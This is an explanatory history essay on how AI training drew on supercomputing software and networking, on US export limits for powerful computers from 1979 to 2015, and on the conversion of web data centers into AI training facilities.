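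Nvidia's cuBLAS, part of CUDA since 2007, offers the same operations under almost the same names. It even stores matrices column by column, as was standard in Fortran, the main scientific programming language of the 1970s. In 2014 Nvidia added cuDNN, which applies the idea to operations specific to neural networks, such as convolution. The 2006 matrix method for convolution needed extra memory for copied image patches. cuDNN makes the copies one tile at a time in the chip's fast memory, so it never stores the whole matrix. Nvidia's engineers reported that Caffe, a popular program for image networks, ran 36% faster with cuDNN. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers now write neural networks, relies on both libraries when it runs on Nvidia's GPUs.

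### Message passing

In most supercomputers since the 1990s, each server has its own memory and cannot directly read another's. Programs have to share data by sending messages between servers, and at first every manufacturer had its own software for this. About 60 people from universities, government laboratories and computer companies agreed on a standard, the Message Passing Interface (MPI), and published it in 1994.

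MPI includes collective operations, in which a whole group of processors takes part. In an all-reduce, each processor contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists. A physicist might use one to add up the energy in a simulation running on a thousand processors. Thakur and Gropp, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, worked on making collective operations faster in a free version of MPI. Their paper, *Improving the Performance of Collective Operations in MPICH*, uses different methods for short and long messages.

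Training needs an all-reduce when several processors share a batch. In this arrangement, called data parallelism, each processor has a full copy of the network and computes a gradient from its own examples. The gradient lists the direction and size of the correction for every weight. To keep the copies identical, all the processors apply the average of their gradients, which they compute with an all-reduce and a division. They must do this at every training step, and for a network the size of AlexNet, each gradient takes up 240 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

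### Four processors in a ring

The simplest all-reduce sends every list to one processor, which adds them up and returns the total. With 128 processors, that processor receives 127 full lists and sends back 127 copies of the total while the others wait. In their 2009 paper *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, Patarasuk and Yuan instead arrange the processors in a ring, where each sends only to the next.

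Each of four processors first cuts its list into four segments, A to D. In this example, each segment is a single number.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Processor 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Processor 3 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Processor 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

In round 1, processor 1 sends its D to processor 2, processor 2 sends its A to processor 3, processor 3 sends its B to processor 4, and processor 4 sends its C to processor 1, at the same time. Each receiver adds the number to its own, so processor 2 now has 4 + 40 = 44 for D. In rounds 2 and 3, each processor passes on the sum it has just computed. After round 3, every processor has the finished total for one segment. In rounds 4 to 6, the processors copy these totals around the ring.

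| Result of round | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 | Processor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (add) | C = 3,003 | D = 44 | A = 110 | B = 2,200 |
| 2 (add) | B = 2,202 | C = 3,033 | D = 444 | A = 1,110 |
| 3 (add) | A = 1,111 | B = 2,222 | C = 3,333 | D = 4,444 |
| 4 (copy) | D = 4,444 | A = 1,111 | B = 2,222 | C = 3,333 |
| 5 (copy) | C = 3,333 | D = 4,444 | A = 1,111 | B = 2,222 |
| 6 (copy) | B = 2,222 | C = 3,333 | D = 4,444 | A = 1,111 |

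Each processor has sent six messages, each a quarter of the list, for a total of 1.5 times the length of the list. With N processors, there are N − 1 rounds of adding and N − 1 rounds of copying, and each message is 1/N of the list, so each processor sends 2(N − 1)/N times the length of the list. With 128 processors, that is 1.98 times, and it stays below 2 however many processors take part.

No method can use less communication than the ring unless it compresses the data. Before any processor can have the total for a segment, each of the other N − 1 must have sent at least one message. At that point the others still lack the total, so each must receive another message. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages per segment, and the ring divides them equally among the processors.

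The ring's weakness is delay, because the number of rounds grows with the number of processors and each message takes time to start. On a cluster with 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan found the ring faster than the usual method only for lists above 256 kilobytes, or 2 kilobytes per message. AlexNet's gradient, cut into 128 pieces, would make messages of almost 2 megabytes, well above that threshold. Training was therefore a nearly ideal use for the ring, although the US National Science Foundation had supported the work as general research on parallel computing.

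### Baidu, Uber and Nvidia

Deep learning researchers took years to adopt the method. The Chinese search company Baidu had an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley under Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, who had both worked on the Stanford system of 2013. According to The Next Platform, the laboratory's first employee was Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked with Coates on that system while at Nvidia. In early 2017 the laboratory published an article about the ring, with code. According to insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017), Baidu called the technique "common in high-performance computing but underused in deep learning" and reported that 40 GPUs had trained a network 31 times as fast as one. Baidu's programmers built their ring from MPI's send and receive operations, according to *Scalable Distributed DNN Training using TensorFlow and CUDA-Aware MPI* (2018).

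Uber adopted Baidu's draft almost at once. Its engineers used TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, which by default sent gradients to separate programs called parameter servers. On 128 GPUs, this wasted about half the computing power. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) report in *Horovod* that two image networks ran at 88% of the ideal speed with the ring, and that users had to add only a few lines to their programs.

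Uber's engineers also replaced Baidu's code with NCCL, a library from Nvidia. Nvidia had aimed to "pattern the library after MPI's collectives", and the first version already used rings to connect GPUs inside one machine. The ring would probably have reached deep learning without Baidu, though perhaps slightly later. NCCL is still the usual choice on Nvidia's hardware, and its commands follow MPI's so closely that Nvidia's *NCCL Developer Guide* says MPI programmers will find them natural to use.

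### Splitting the network itself

Data parallelism alone fails when a network is too big for one chip, so developers also divide the network. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. They have to combine partial results in every layer and often wait for one another. Krizhevsky used an early version when he divided AlexNet's layers between two gaming cards.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its output to the next chip. If four chips process a batch as a whole, each works only a quarter of the time. With the batch split into twelve parts, the last chip finishes after fifteen steps, and each chip has worked for twelve of them, or 80% of the time.

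Large training runs combine all three methods, and engineers assign work to chips according to the network delays between them. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's cluster, which fills several buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks is 7 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. Chips that share a matrix multiplication are therefore placed close together. Full copies of the model can be in different buildings, because they exchange gradients less often and can do much of the exchange while they calculate.

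### InfiniBand

In an ordinary network connection, the operating systems at both ends handle and copy each message. A group of large computer companies introduced InfiniBand in 2000. It lets a network card read or write another computer's memory directly, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The companies hoped InfiniBand would replace most connections in ordinary data centers. It didn't, but supercomputer builders wanted the shorter delays, and by 2015 about half of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used it. The main supplier was Mellanox, an Israeli company. Researchers at Ohio State University wrote a version of MPI for InfiniBand, called MVAPICH, and later extended it so that Mellanox cards could read the memory of Nvidia's GPUs without going through the processor.

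RDMA sped up training much more for some networks than for others. Sergeev and Del Balso compared it with ordinary connections at the same nominal speed. Two image networks trained only 3 to 4% faster with RDMA, but a third, which had many more weights and so a much larger gradient, trained 30% faster. Language models have far more weights than any of these three networks.

Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox for $6.9 billion in 2019 and completed the purchase in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It could then sell GPUs, the links inside a server and the network between servers as one product. Supercomputing centers that wanted InfiniBand now had to buy it from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

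Instead of InfiniBand, AI companies can use RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet, the standard network of offices and web companies. Meta's multi-building cluster uses it. Meta also designs its own chips, and *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these with network hardware built into the chip package. Each chip has ten links of 800 gigabits per second, for a combined bandwidth of a trillion bytes per second. The software that sets up these links still uses functions whose names begin with "ibv", short for "InfiniBand verbs".

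### Public laboratories as customers

In 2012, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee switched on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. AlexNet was trained on two that same year. Titan cost about $97 million. Even if Nvidia had received the whole price, it would have made up little more than 2% of the company's sales that year, which were about $4.3 billion, and a far larger share came from game players.

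Laboratories mattered more for requesting features that games don't need: 64-bit arithmetic, memory that corrects its own errors, and fast links between processors. AI has little use for 64-bit arithmetic, but a training run that lasts weeks on thousands of chips needs the other two. The US Department of Energy also paid for research directly. It gave Nvidia about $12 million in 2012, and from 2017 it divided $258 million among six companies, including Nvidia.

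Titan's successor, Summit, opened in 2018 with 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs and an InfiniBand network from Mellanox. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at about $200 million in 2025 dollars and ranks it as the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019. The V100 was the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores, so a public laboratory was among the largest early buyers of hardware designed for AI. But Summit's main purpose was science, and few AI developers of the time could have used a machine that big.

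Companies soon overtook the laboratories. By March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, was more than 50 times as fast as Summit in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues estimate that governments and universities owned about 60% of AI supercomputing power in 2019 and 15% in 2025. Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total, but governments disclose more than companies do, so the true public share was probably lower. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026) write in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that science used to influence chip designers by buying the first and largest machines, but no longer can under current ways of buying computers.

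### Simulations and training runs

A simulation and a training run can use the same machine, but they make different demands on it. Many simulations need higher precision, and they also need neighboring processors to exchange data quickly. A weather program typically gives each processor one patch of the map, and after every time step each processor sends the values along its patch's borders to the processors handling the adjacent patches. These messages are often small, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Training relies mainly on collective operations, in which large groups of processors exchange a lot of data. *System architecture*, a supercomputer engineer's notes, says that training reads and writes little data in storage for the amount of arithmetic it does. AI clusters can therefore keep data on drives inside each server, whereas scientific machines usually have a large shared storage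 system.

Large training runs took over supercomputing's way of coping with failures. A conventional MPI program stops when one processor fails, because a weather forecast, for example, is useless if part of the atmosphere is missing. The program therefore saves its state regularly and restarts from the last save after a failure. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Automatic restarts still kept the machine training more than 90% of the time.

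Restarting the whole cluster after every failure wastes too much time at 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes. A restart can take 10 minutes, which leaves 8 for training, or 44% of the time. Unlike most simulations, training can continue without part of its work. The cluster trains many copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its copy stops, and the others continue without that copy's share of the examples. When the copy returns, it fetches the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero to the next all-reduce, after which all copies are identical again. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the estimated share of useful time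 to 80%. Skipping examples did not noticeably harm the model, but Meta tested this with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated to larger clusters.

Training does not tolerate every kind of error. A faulty chip sometimes returns wrong numbers without warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. An error this large does not average out as rounding errors do, and the all-reduce can spread it to every copy of the model.

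### What AI companies have rebuilt

The largest AI developers have replaced much of what they took from supercomputing, because it no longer suited them. NCCL runs its collectives mostly on the GPUs, and it copies data into one buffer before sending it and out of another when it arrives. This takes computing power away from training and breaks messages into pieces too small for Meta's long connections. Meta therefore wrote its own library, NCCLX, in which ordinary processors direct the exchange and data can travel without the extra copies. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX started training runs up to 11 times as fast with 96,000 GPUs and shortened each training step by up to 12%. On Meta's own chip, dedicated circuits carry out the collectives and leave the main processors free. Chinese companies and universities have built another replacement for NCCL, which sped up training by as much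 as 5%, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). Developers took other tools from web companies. OpenAI, for example, manages its training jobs with Kubernetes, which Google developed to run online services.

The replacements still rely heavily on methods from supercomputing. When rings became too slow over the long distances in Meta's network, its engineers turned to older methods from MPI libraries, which Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp had described for scientific clusters in *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*. In one, processors exchange data in pairs, and each has twice as much after every round. Gathering data from 1,024 processors this way takes 10 rounds, compared with 1,023 in a ring. Pavan Balaji, who worked on both of Meta's libraries, had earlier led the development of MPICH at Argonne.

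AI companies can now pay for such work themselves and no longer need laboratories to order the hardware. The algorithms are public, so nobody could withdraw them. Anyone who wanted to slow AI by restricting what it took from supercomputing would have to control the network equipment, some of which scientific supercomputers also need.

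## Export limits on powerful computers before the AI boom, 1979 to 2015

The United States tried to keep its most powerful computers away from hostile countries while letting ordinary ones be sold freely. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president control exports of civilian goods with military uses. Officials worried that foreign governments would use American computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. The controls limited who could buy the machines but not the total number sold, so they were not an attempt at selective slowing. But officials faced the same problem of writing a rule that would restrict some computers but not others.

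Until the mid-1980s, sales of almost every computer to a communist country needed approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, recounts how personal computers made this impossible, because companies in many countries were making millions of small machines that nobody could track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT. Supercomputers were easier to control because only American and Japanese companies were serious suppliers. From 1984 the two governments jointly restricted about ten machines, which they listed by name, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold.

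### Composite theoretical performance

The number was composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate it from a computer's specifications without running a program. For each arithmetic unit, they multiplied the number of operations per second by a factor for precision:

factor = 1/3 + bits / 96

This gives 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit. The fastest unit counted in full, and each further unit that shared its memory counted for 75%. A computer with four units sharing memory, each doing 500 million 64-bit operations per second, had a CTP of 500 + 3 × 0.75 × 500 = 1,625 MTOPS. Processors that did not share memory could count for much less, because exchanging data slowed them down.

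From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy nearly anything, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the debate was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report written for Congress. Its entries from 1996 on show the performance level above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a license.

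| Date | Limit | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | First definition of a supercomputer in MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan; the US had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 for military buyers from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Announced with other increases |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | The separate military limit ended during 2000 |
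| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Announced in January |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New formula |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002 because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Processors became faster, and manufacturers began putting several in one machine. By early 1993, some of the workstations Silicon Graphics made for engineers and film studios legally counted as supercomputers, and an employee challenged President Clinton about it when he visited. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, around the level at which a Chinese company had needed a license in 1996.

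The military tasks did not become harder at the same rate. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, complained in *Export Controls* (2002) that the president's case for the latest increase in the limit focused on how widely available the computers were. Wide availability is a good reason to give up a limit that can't be enforced, but it doesn't show that the sales are harmless.

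### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues tried to work out where an export limit could do any good. They started from three conditions: an important military problem must require a powerful computer, a hostile country must be able to use the solution, and some feature of the computer must let governments control it.

The last condition sets a floor, which is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot track. A computer is hard to track if it is small, cheap and sold through dealers, if thousands are in use, or if the owner can upgrade it without help. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge servers, many through other companies. A customer could buy a small version and add processors later, so officials had to assume that anyone could obtain the largest version. The researchers put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They assumed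 that such machines became impossible to control about two years after launch, so they could predict the floor from products already on sale. They expected it to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The ceiling is the least computing power that makes the feared task worth doing. It often depends on how soon the result is needed. An aircraft designer can wait overnight, but a ship's defenses must respond to a missile within seconds. The team asked specialists to name the smallest computer they could manage with, then looked up its CTP. The requirements for one group of weapons research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and those for a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, started at about 10,000.

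In 1995 a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS could therefore have worked. A limit below the floor would have burdened sellers without stopping determined buyers, and one above 7,000 would have allowed the export of computers powerful enough for the first group of tasks. But the floor rises every year, while the computing power a given task requires stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods. Once the floor passes that requirement, no limit can prevent the task, and the controls are useful only if more demanding tasks remain. The researchers concluded that this had already happened to basic nuclear weapons design and code breaking.

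GAO questioned the floor in an earlier *Export Controls* report, from 1998, objecting that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The objection has some merit, because the researchers inferred from how companies sold the machines that governments would lose track of them, and their two-year rule was based on judgment. Their conclusion was still sensible for computers that thousands of customers could upgrade themselves.

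Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding tasks that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and severely held back without a computer whose export could be controlled.

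The test also applies to AI. Widely sold gaming cards help set the floor, and the ceiling depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent the training of models with a given ability, the ceiling falls as better methods reduce the computing needed. A limit aimed only at the largest training runs could rise along with the floor, because those runs use more computing each year.

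### The Power Mac G4

The 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was below the researchers' floor from the start. In 1997 Congress added a second requirement at the same threshold. Before exporting a faster computer to any Tier 3 buyer, civilian or military, a company had to notify the Commerce Department and give officials ten days to demand a license application. The company also had to report on the shipment afterward.

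Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on August 31, 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) sets out the rules then in force, which let Apple sell the G4 to civilian buyers in China or Russia without a license if it gave notice and no agency objected. Military buyers needed a license. Each transaction that required notice needed its own form, which took about 45 minutes to fill in by hand.

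The government was already changing the rule. In July, officials had said at a Bureau of Export Administration briefing that controlling computers below 6,500 MTOPS was "simply not practical", and named ordinary office servers as examples. President Clinton notified Congress of the change five weeks before the G4's launch. After a required six-month review, the threshold for the notice requirement rose to 6,500 MTOPS on January 23, 2000, so the requirement no longer covered the G4.

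Apple claimed in a television advertisement that the government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" for the first time, according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. The G4 had only crossed a general limit for civilian computers with possible military uses, and no regulator had classified it as a weapon. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, also said that the company could not export it to more than 50 countries. Legally, Apple could still export it to most civilian buyers there, but his claim may have been close to the truth in practice, because a company that sells through shops cannot easily file a form for each customer. An Associated Press report, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), said more carefully that Apple had been "unable to market" the machine in those countries until January. Some press articles still repeat Jobs's stronger claim,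 including Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

The notices mostly concerned harmless sales. In *Computer Export Controls*, GAO counted 4,092 high-performance computers that the government approved for China, Russia and other sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Only 141, or 3.4%, had required a license. Supporters preferred another figure, presented at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that October, which showed that officials had demanded a license application for more than 10% of notices because of security concerns. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of approved computers and the second is a share of notices. The procedure identified some worrying buyers, but it also caused paperwork and delay for many others.

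### The PlayStation 2

In April 2000, a few weeks after Sony began selling the PlayStation 2 game console in Japan, the Japanese trade ministry placed it under export controls as a general-purpose product with possible military uses. Newspapers reported that its graphics hardware was good enough to guide a missile. The controls required a permit for large shipments but did not ban exports, and Sony launched the console in North America that October.

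In December the American website WorldNetDaily reported that Iraq had bought up to 4,000 consoles, perhaps to build a military supercomputer. No evidence of such a machine emerged. The idea had some basis, since in 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois connected about 70 PlayStation 2s to run scientific programs, at a cost of around $50,000. But each console had only 32 megabytes of memory and an ordinary network connection. Thousands of them would have had high theoretical arithmetic speed but far too little memory and communication capacity for most weapons simulations, a weakness that a measure of theoretical operations mostly did not capture.

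### Adjusted peak performance

In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which about 40 countries had agreed on in December 2005. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP overstated some computers' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two because it counted operations on short numbers, performed by circuits added to cheap processors for sound and video. It also made collections of cheap processors look as useful as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and did better on many weapons programs.

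The new formula counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. With a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, the unit of the result, a vector machine needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines needed one above 2.5 trillion. The weights were a rough estimate of how the two types compared on real programs. Officials had considered measuring memory and interconnect speed directly, but the alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

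APP largely stopped the export limits from catching personal computers. The G4 got most of its speed from a unit that worked on four 32-bit numbers at once, and APP did not count those calculations. The G4's APP would have been at most about 0.0003 weighted teraflops, less than a two-thousandth of the limit. The formula also left out processors connected by ordinary local networks, although China already had clusters of commodity computers among the world's 500 fastest machines. A rule covering such clusters would have been unenforceable, but without one a buyer could assemble a powerful system from uncontrolled parts. Regulators also still had to raise the limit as computers got faster, and by 2018 it was 29 weighted teraflops.

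The change to adjusted peak performance (APP) made the measure better suited to nuclear simulation but excluded the low-precision arithmetic that deep learning would soon need. Nobody seems to have intended this effect on AI. Graphics cards in early 2006 had no 64-bit arithmetic, so their APP was zero, although researchers had already trained small neural networks on them. Total processing performance, the current US measure for AI chips, counts low-precision arithmetic again.

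### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

The next prominent case depended more on who the buyer was than on a computer's rating. Tianhe-2, a supercomputer designed by China's National University of Defense Technology, had been the world's fastest since June 2013. It contained 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, and its operators planned to add more Intel chips. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a license to supply them, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department put the university and three supercomputing centers on a list of restricted buyers, citing suspected work on nuclear weapons. Intel could still sell to other Chinese customers, so this control was far more selective than a limit in MTOPS.

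In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used 40,960 processors of Chinese design. It ran the standard supercomputer test at 93 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 33.9 × 10¹⁵ for Tianhe-2. Many observers concluded that the refusal had backfired, because Intel had lost sales and China had gained a faster computer and a reason to fund its own chips.

The dates make that hard to believe of TaihuLight itself, because designing a processor and building a machine around it usually takes several years, and a smaller Sunway supercomputer had already used Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggested. It was initially about a third slower than Tianhe-2 on a second test that depends heavily on memory.

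The other reading is that the refusal delayed one laboratory and had little to do with TaihuLight. The best evidence that the refusal encouraged domestic chips is that the university replaced the missing Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000. But the university presented the design in July 2015, so soon after the refusal that work had probably begun earlier. The upgraded Tianhe-2 was finished about two years late and still used Intel's Xeons as its main processors.

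## Data centers built for web services become places to train AI, 2003 to 2026

The 2006 export formula left out processors connected by ordinary local networks. Google already ran its search engine on clusters of this kind, with more than 15,000 PCs in 2003. *Web Search for a Planet*, by Google engineers Barroso, Dean and Hölzle (2003), compared the installation in size with the largest supercomputers.

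Google and its rivals designed such clusters for search, and later for advertising, video and rented servers. When AI developers needed thousands of processors in one place, a few companies already had the buildings, the electricity and people who knew how to run them.

### Cheap machines that fail

A single Google search in 2003 read hundreds of megabytes. To answer quickly, Google divided its index of the web into pieces, called shards, and stored copies of each shard on several PCs. Each query went to one PC per shard, and a program merged the results. If a PC failed, the software used the other copies of its shard, and the search engine lost only a little capacity.

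Google could therefore buy cheap, unreliable hardware. Barroso and colleagues priced a rack of 88 ordinary servers, with 176 processors, at about $278,000. A high-end server with only eight similar processors cost about $758,000, which was about 60 times as much per processor. Much of the extra money bought reliability and fast connections between processors, which search did not need.

By 2018 the idea had grown into what *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2018) calls a warehouse-scale computer. This is a building full of similar servers that belong to one company and mostly run a few very large programs, whereas a traditional data center houses many unrelated systems, often from different companies. In a warehouse-scale computer, management software assigns work to the machines and moves it when they fail. Operators reported that a server restarted between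 1.2 and 16 times a year on average, so a program running on thousands of servers might have to handle a failure every hour. The building also needs its own electrical substation, backup batteries, generators and a large cooling system.

AI researchers inside these companies could borrow the machines, as Google's researchers did for the 2012 experiment with 16,000 processor cores. They also had the companies' data. Google, for example, kept dozens of copies of the web on its clusters and owned YouTube. This advantage was limited because outsiders could get web text for free. OpenAI took most of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages.

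Web companies also had a profitable use for GPUs before chatbots existed. Facebook originally ranked posts from a user's friends, typically a few hundred people. When short videos became popular in the late 2010s, its owner, now called Meta, had to choose videos for each user from all those on the platform. Meta (2025) recounts that it built clusters of 4,000 GPUs to train the neural networks that make these choices, though a typical training job used only 128. After language models became popular in 2022, Meta's engineers were able to expand their jobs to 2,000 and then 4,000 GPUs within weeks because the company had already bought the hardware to recommend videos.

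### GPUs by the hour

Amazon had been renting out ordinary servers for several years when it added GPUs in November 2010. Customers could rent a server with two Nvidia Tesla M2050s for $2.10 an hour, with "no upfront investment or long-term commitment" (Amazon, 2010). AWS's blog post *New EC2 Instance Type* recommended the servers for scientific computing, rendering and media processing, but did not mention neural networks.

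Renting one of these servers for five and a half days, about as long as AlexNet took to train, would have cost around $280. The two gaming cards that Krizhevsky used cost roughly $1,000, enough to rent the server for 20 days. Renting therefore suited students and start-ups that needed a GPU occasionally, but buying gaming cards was cheaper for a researcher who trained networks all year. Cloud rental made deep learning easier to try, but the early breakthroughs did not depend on it.

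Access to existing data centers mattered more once the largest models needed thousands of GPUs. In 2020 Microsoft announced a cluster built exclusively for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. Microsoft said it was among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers. The cluster was housed in the data centers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, so OpenAI did not have to find a building, a power supply or operating staff. Few start-ups could have arranged all that themselves, and it would have taken any of them a long time.

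The machine had little in common with Google's racks of PCs. Each GPU server had a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, so Microsoft had in effect put a supercomputer in a cloud data center.

### Where web data centers stopped fitting

Web companies save money by limiting the capacity of the connections between racks. In an example from Barroso and colleagues' 2018 book, a switch with 48 ports connects the 40 servers in a rack and uses its other eight ports to reach the rest of the building. If all 40 servers send data out of the rack at once, each gets 20 gigabits per second instead of its normal 100. This rarely happens with search, because the servers work mostly independently, but it happens at every step of data-parallel training. A network designed for search would therefore leave expensive GPUs waiting for data.

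Slow machines are also a much bigger problem for training than for web services. A web company can send a failed request to another server, and the user may not notice. A conventional training step finishes only when the slowest GPU does, so one GPU running at half speed can hold back 4,000. Meta says it worked with suppliers and the rest of the industry to reduce interruptions about fiftyfold.

Electricity and heat caused the most trouble for the buildings. Google's 2003 rack drew about 10 kilowatts and needed 400 watts per square foot, but commercial data centers of the time could handle only 70 to 150. Operators had to add special cooling or leave empty floor around the rack. In 2025 Meta was installing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in a pair of racks that together drew about 140 kilowatts. Nvidia's standard version, still in wide use in 2026, fits the 72 GPUs into one rack, which needs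 about 14 times as much power as Google's did. Designers expect power per rack to keep rising. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an advanced rack could match the peak demand of 65 households by 2027.

Air can't easily remove that much heat. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, a 10-kilowatt rack needs about half a cubic meter of air per second and a 140-kilowatt rack nearly 8. Water that warms by the same amount can remove 140 kilowatts at little more than 2 liters per second. Newer data centers therefore pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. Meta's older buildings had no liquid supply, so each pair of GPU racks needed four more racks of equipment to transfer heat from the liquid to the air in the room.

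An old building used for AI would also have to leave most of its floor empty, because the newer racks use so much more power. A building with 20 megawatts for its hardware could run 2,000 racks like Google's but only about 140 of the newer ones.

The best location for a data center also changed. Google directed each query to a nearby cluster because users notice delays. No user waits for a training step, so a company can train wherever it finds enough electricity. Meta is building its largest site, Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, on land more than three times the size of Central Park. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the computing hardware there will need 2,064 megawatts by the end of 2029. Companies that run models for users have some reason to stay near cities, but distance within a country adds only hundredths of a second to the seconds a chatbot takes to answer.

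### Meta tears down a half-built data center

Meta began clearing land in Temple, Texas, in April 2022 for a data center with its usual H-shaped design. It stopped work that December, according to *Meta resumes construction of Texas and Idaho data centers*, in the trade publication DCD. A company spokesman, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta just halted a major data centre project to focus on AI*, said that large-scale AI "requires a different type of data center". Meta was redesigning eleven projects, and by April 2023 it had demolished the unfinished building in Temple.

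Alan Duong, who led Meta's data center engineering, described the company's new design in DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*. Liquid would cool the GPUs, air would cool the ordinary servers, and a row of racks could draw two to nine times as much power as before. The engineers removed several layers of electrical equipment between the transformer and the racks so that the same row could hold either GPUs or ordinary servers. Meta expected the design to cost 31% less and take half as long to build.

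Meta considered constructing buildings only for AI but decided against it, because about 95% of its infrastructure still supported conventional work and AI training needs stored data nearby. Duong also worried that AI hardware might not become as dense as everyone predicted. A building for both kinds of work cost a little more, but Meta could change what it put inside.

The first two buildings in Temple opened in December 2025, more than two and a half years after the demolition, and a third followed in September 2026. Before they opened, Meta had created a cluster of 129,000 H100s within months by "emptying out five production data centers". An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the cluster would have drawn around 165 megawatts, or 33 per building. That is close to the "low 10s of megawatts" that Meta gives as the usual supply for one of its buildings.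 The old buildings had the wrong cooling and too much floor space, but they were already connected to the grid, which saved Meta years.

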